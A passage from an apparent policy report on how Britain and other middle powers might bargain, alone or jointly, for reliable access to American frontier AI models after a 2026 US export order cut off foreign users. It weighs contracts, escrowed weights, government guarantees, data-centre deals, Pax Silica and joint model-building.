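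Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British firms has been building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that this spending cannot guarantee continued access to American frontier models, and conclude that Britain's remaining risk is mainly diplomatic.

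## What bargains can smaller states strike, alone or together?

Britain can spend £2 billion on computers and still lose access to a model because of a letter from the US Commerce Department, so it also has to bargain. A supplier state can sincerely promise access and then break the promise a year later after a security scare or a quarrel about tariffs, and no court is likely to enforce it. Economists call this a commitment problem. A smaller state can rely on such a promise roughly to the extent that the supplier would lose by breaking it.

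Suppose Washington would gain something it values at $500 million by cutting Portugal off from American AI systems, and would lose $200 million in sales and goodwill. It will probably do so even if it has signed a promise not to. If Portugal can raise the loss to $1 billion, Washington should keep its promise even when relations are bad. But Portugal can't know how much Washington would gain, and that amount can rise suddenly, as it may have done when officials read the report from Amazon's researchers. Britain's threat in 2006 to leave the F-35 programme gave it leverage because Washington still wanted Britain's signature.

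### Who controls the hub

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how some states gain so much power over others. Much of the world economy runs through networks with a few hubs, such as the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A state with legal power over a hub can cut others off and watch what passes through. Farrell and Newman call these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes their description of Washington as "a spider at the heart of a global web".

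Woodward and Rogoyski apply this account to AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. They describe the June order as closing a chokepoint. Anthropic's promise to report patterns of misuse to the US government looks like a small example of the panopticon effect.

On this account, coercion eventually hurts the supplier, because customers start looking for alternatives and look harder each time. But the harm comes late, so the officials who sent the letter in 2026 are unaffected when a ministry stops using American AI in 2029.

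### Notice, refunds and deposited weights

No contract could have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. A clause guaranteeing 90 days' notice would have failed too, since it protects a buyer only against the vendor's own decisions, such as retiring a model.

A refund is easier to honour, but it doesn't replace the service. A ministry that pays $2 million a year would have got back about $100,000 for the June outage. A larger fixed payment, owed whatever the reason for the outage, would work more like insurance. It could pay for extra customs officers, and it would give the vendor another reason to lobby for a quick settlement. However, insurers rely on customers not all claiming at once, as they would after an order like the one in June, so a vendor would charge heavily for such a clause or refuse it.

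Companies that rely on a small software supplier sometimes make it deposit its source code with an independent agent, who releases the code if the supplier fails. A state could ask a vendor to deposit a model's weights in the same way. An American order would stop an agent in New York from releasing the weights. It would be harder to enforce against an agent in Zurich, but the June letter also required a licence for re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. By the Commerce Department's reading, a Swiss agent who handed the weights to a Portuguese ministry would have broken American law, so an agent with American clients or an American bank would probably refuse to release them.

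The ministry would be safer if it already held the encrypted weights and needed only a key from the agent, though the vendor would still need a licence to export the weights. This arrangement would probably not have helped in June, because Fable 5 was three days old. A deposit made in the spring would have contained one of Anthropic's older models, which never stopped working.

### Promises between governments

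A guarantee from the US government would at least come from the party that gives the orders. Woodward and Rogoyski list negotiated access guarantees first among their proposed measures. Chatham House advises states that align with one AI power to practise "informed dependence", which includes putting the terms in writing and monitoring the risks. It also warns that alignment depends on one superpower staying "both willing and able" to provide access.

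If Britain had held a written guarantee in June, its diplomats could have cited it on the Friday evening, and American officials might have drafted an exemption. But Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it couldn't have identified the British ones. An access guarantee therefore needs a list of verified government accounts that the vendor can keep running, though the same list would make it easier to cut off exactly those accounts.

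Agreements with Washington also tend to spread into other subjects. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described one example in an interview with 80,000 Hours during the shutdown. Britain and the United States had signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, which included data centres. In December 2025 the Americans brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI later went back on part of its British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. If a broad agreement includes an access guarantee, that guarantee could be used as leverage in a later dispute over food standards.

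Allies had more say over some older export controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, which worked by consensus. A similar body for AI models would let a British or Japanese official see a proposed restriction before it took effect. It would not guarantee supply, and an emergency order could still bypass it.

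Trusted-partner status did little to protect foreign organisations' access in June. Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations on 2 June, and the order shut them out ten days later (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026, *Access is Not Safety*). The first partners to get Mythos 5 back were all American. Leicht thinks allies can get this kind of access only by meeting security standards that the US government will probably write. These would cover a firm's computer systems, its general security and its ties to China.

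The last condition may already have mattered. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, recalled a report in Wired that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration linked to China. The Commerce Department has not given this as its reason. If the report is right, Anthropic's choice of SK Telecom as a partner contributed to all the others losing access.

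### Making a cut-off expensive

In May 2026, a month before the shutdown, Leicht's *Cut Off* made its main proposal that allies offer American companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for data centres in return for a contractual right to frontier models. The host could cut the power if the company broke the contract, which would give the company a reason to keep it.

Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. If the equipment loses its value over five years, each idle week wastes about $150 million. A company with an idle data centre would therefore have good reason to ask Washington to exempt the host country, and so would Nvidia if it had a stake in the project. Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government partly because the companies would then lobby for the host country.

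In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht also says he thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt in one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. He estimates that a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months. None of the existing arrangements he discusses guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates had trouble getting permission to import the chips at all, and the negotiations for a data centre in Norway took place before anyone was urgently worried about access.

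This arrangement would not have restored Fable 5 in June, as Leicht more or less concedes. He calls the shutdown a "red herring" because the contract would promise parity with the American market, and Americans had lost Fable 5 as well. American organisations did have better access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, but Leicht thinks shared security standards matter more than data centres when a model is restricted. His proposal protects against a future in which ordinary American firms can buy the best models and foreign firms can't. That is a reasonable risk to insure against, but the contract would be the wrong choice for a defence ministry trying to protect its cyber defenders.

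Some smaller states already supply things that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the fast memory used with them, and Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) argues that positions like these are valuable in almost every future. They matter most if progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have the means and the motive to restrict access.

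China showed in 2025 that withholding critical supplies can work. According to HIIA's *Pax Silica*, China's new export controls on rare earths and magnets forced the United States to compromise on tariffs. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Beijing had "pointed a bazooka at the supply chains". But the Netherlands, unlike China, depends on American troops and intelligence. If it withheld ASML's chipmaking machines, Washington could retaliate in defence or trade, and the supply of chips might not fall for months. Withholding them would have achieved little during a shutdown that lasted less than three weeks.

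Leicht is himself unsure that mutual dependence is enough. It can deter officials only if they consider how their decision affects the other state. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the order, Leicht (2026) observes that officials had not seriously considered its effect on allies, and concludes that "no interdependence and rational economic incentive truly binds this sort of administration".

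The American companies' need for foreign revenue may be a stronger restraint. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by Willison (2026), points out that a new model earns its best margins in the first few months after release, so every week of delay reduces profits. He adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government approves. That need for revenue protects foreign customers of general products like Fable 5, but it protects them much less if the government wants to restrict a specialised model that few people buy.

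### The American offer

The US government's answer to these worries is Pax Silica, an effort it leads to secure AI supply chains. It began on 12 December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht saw it as a way to rebuild the Western alliance on an exchange in which allies contribute chipmaking, minerals and advanced production.

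Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, argues against national self-sufficiency in AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments that each pledge a national cloud and a national model, then spend billions on companies that duplicate one another's work. He says their markets would be too small, and the Americans would have moved on to the next breakthrough by the time they had copied one. Helberg would rather each country contributed what it does best, such as minerals, talent or capital. He cites 5G mobile networks, for which American companies bought the radio equipment from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run over it.

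Helberg is right that forty separate attempts at a frontier model would be wasteful, since they would very likely produce forty weak models. His 5G example supports his case less well. If the supplier's government becomes unfriendly, an installed radio mast keeps working, but a hosted model can stop the same day. American carriers could also choose among suppliers in several countries, and Washington had worked to keep out the Chinese supplier Huawei because it did not trust Beijing.

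Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around allies* dates Helberg's essay to 23 June, eleven days into his government's ban on any foreigner using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Helberg doesn't mention the ban. A government could accept his whole argument about duplication and still want to know what happens if its partner stops supplying it. Pax Silica gives it no legal protection, since the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the agreement as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy.

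Pablo Chavez, an analyst quoted in CEPA's *Pax Silica*, sees the obligations as one-sided because Washington asked its partners to coordinate export controls while it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee.

Membership may also come with stricter conditions. Conduction's *Vae Victis* (2026), a company blog that cites Reuters, reports that in August an American official said partners couldn't have it both ways. It also describes a draft letter to about three dozen partners, including the European Union, with the warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". A blog's summary of a draft is weak evidence of policy. But if the United States does ask for exclusivity, a partner might have to give up Chinese open-weight models, its fallback if American supply stopped.

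### Buying together

Brookings argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they could keep some real choice by pooling their assets and opening their public procurement to one another. Judith Dada, writing in The Economist after the shutdown, proposed a coalition that would bargain for access to American models. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, summarises what each member would bring, from Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory to Canadian and Norwegian energy. Each country's contribution is fragile alone, since Washington could put pressure on one government more easily than on ten.

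The same pressure could also break up the coalition. South Korea hosts American troops and might prefer a private exemption to a public quarrel. GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* argues that middle powers don't act as a bloc and often have conflicting interests, although they form small groups for particular purposes. These groups seem to be multiplying. Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* finds in a new database that technology agreements among middle powers are increasing rapidly. However, more agreements don't necessarily mean more reliable commitments, because agreements are easy to sign.

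Pooled purchasing would give small governments only limited bargaining power. Fifty states each spending $2 million a year would together spend $100 million a year, about the same as the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic at its maximum, and the Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted. Leicht adds that customers have less power over AI companies than over ordinary software companies. Another copy of a word processor costs almost nothing to supply, but every answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips that could serve other customers.

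Fifty buyers negotiating together could still win better contract terms than one, though those terms would not bind the Commerce Department. The buyers could share a lawyer who knows what to ask for, and a vendor might accept one standard clause requiring notice of classifier changes more readily than fifty different ones.

Shared evaluation looks like a better investment. Ten states that paid $2 million each could run a $20 million testing programme that none would fund alone. The programme would also give them something to trade, because a vendor and its government benefit when skilled outsiders find a dangerous flaw before an attacker does. Having this to offer seems to have helped Britain recover its early access in October. But partners can share staff and costs and still have to work under the supplier's rules, as they do at the F-35 laboratories in Florida.

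### Building together

Galileo is the usual model for gaining independence jointly. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, allies and rivals of the United States built alternatives to GPS because it might deny them access in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their systems. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal.

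A joint system makes its members dependent on one another. Britain helped to pay for Galileo but lost access to the encrypted service for governments when it left the European Union. A state that joins a shared AI project should settle in advance what it may keep if it leaves.

Britain, Italy and Japan have tried to settle early who may modify the fighter they are developing together. They announced the programme in December 2022 and want the aircraft in service in 2035. Each country expects to be free to modify its own version, which Britain could not get with the F-35. They can bargain over this because all three are designing the aircraft. A thirteen-year wait would make this approach useless for a frontier model, because several generations of models would come and go before delivery.

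The European Union's planned AI gigafactories are large centres meant to give European developers more computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an earlier plan for four or five, each with about 100,000 processors. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of seven for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. At 100,000 processors each, the seven would have 700,000 in total, compared with some 550,000 already at Colossus 2, a single American installation belonging to SpaceXAI.

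The gigafactories will also use imported chips, and industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States. Based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a cluster of that size, all seven together would draw roughly 0.9 to 1.3 gigawatts. Leicht thinks one country would need to offer an American company about that much power in return for guaranteed access. Europe could offer some of the gigafactories' capacity in such a deal, but that would leave less for its own developers.

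Leicht's *The Moonshot* estimates that a serious joint attempt at a frontier model would cost $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275 billion to $300 billion would buy about three million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. The seven gigafactories would supply less than a quarter of those chips. Another $25 billion would buy roughly half of the existing AI companies in the member countries, for their staff and technology. The most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at first, because they still expect to do better through their own relations with Washington.

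Such a coalition would have its own commitment problem. The United States could offer one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls if it left. Leicht proposes collecting most of the money and other resources at the start, so that a member that leaves loses its investment. But this also makes it harder to persuade a finance minister to support joining.

The joint project would also depend on American chips and, at first, on American programming agents, so Washington could slow it down early. Members might trade chipmaking equipment for supplies. They would also have to move quickly. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. He doesn't expect the project to happen and still prefers integration with the American supply chain. He would change his mind if Washington blocked the exchange of data centres for access and there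 were political will for a joint project.

A cheaper plan would be to build an open model that stays a few months behind the best. Leicht thinks the Americans would resent it, because it would make their most dangerous capabilities available to everyone and undercut their companies' prices. Chinese companies already publish models not far behind the frontier, so an allied model would add less to either problem than he suggests. It would mainly be useful as a second source if Beijing stopped the releases.

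### What the diplomacy of 2026 offers

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the June controls ended. European allies wanted access to models like Mythos for cyber defence, but Stanciuc reported beforehand that the subject would barely feature on the official agenda. Any assurance the allies received had little visible effect. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain, a NATO member, until American officials had tested them.

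Two later initiatives deal more directly with AI, and the table sets them beside Pax Silica.

| Initiative | Who takes part | Does it guarantee access? | Does it guarantee an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | The United States and its partners | No; the declaration is non-binding | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | No | No; it promises outside testing "where appropriate" |
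| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | Britain wants to negotiate it through the G20 in 2027 | Not among its announced aims | Independent checks are an aim, not yet a right |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, have signed the Paris Call. Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, so a ministry that uses either product could learn of a dangerous flaw sooner. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web. The call also sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a buyer who wants a particular test still has to get the vendor to agree to it.

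Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact mainly to keep humans in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says it would also cover disclosure of risks and incidents. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could include the two supplier states that the Paris Call lacks. Those two governments would also lose the most from a binding right of inspection, so Britain could ask them for something narrower, such as a few weeks' notice before either cuts off another member's hospitals or cyber defenders, with an exception for emergencies. Washington treated the events of June as an emergency, so that clause might not have kept Fable 5 running.
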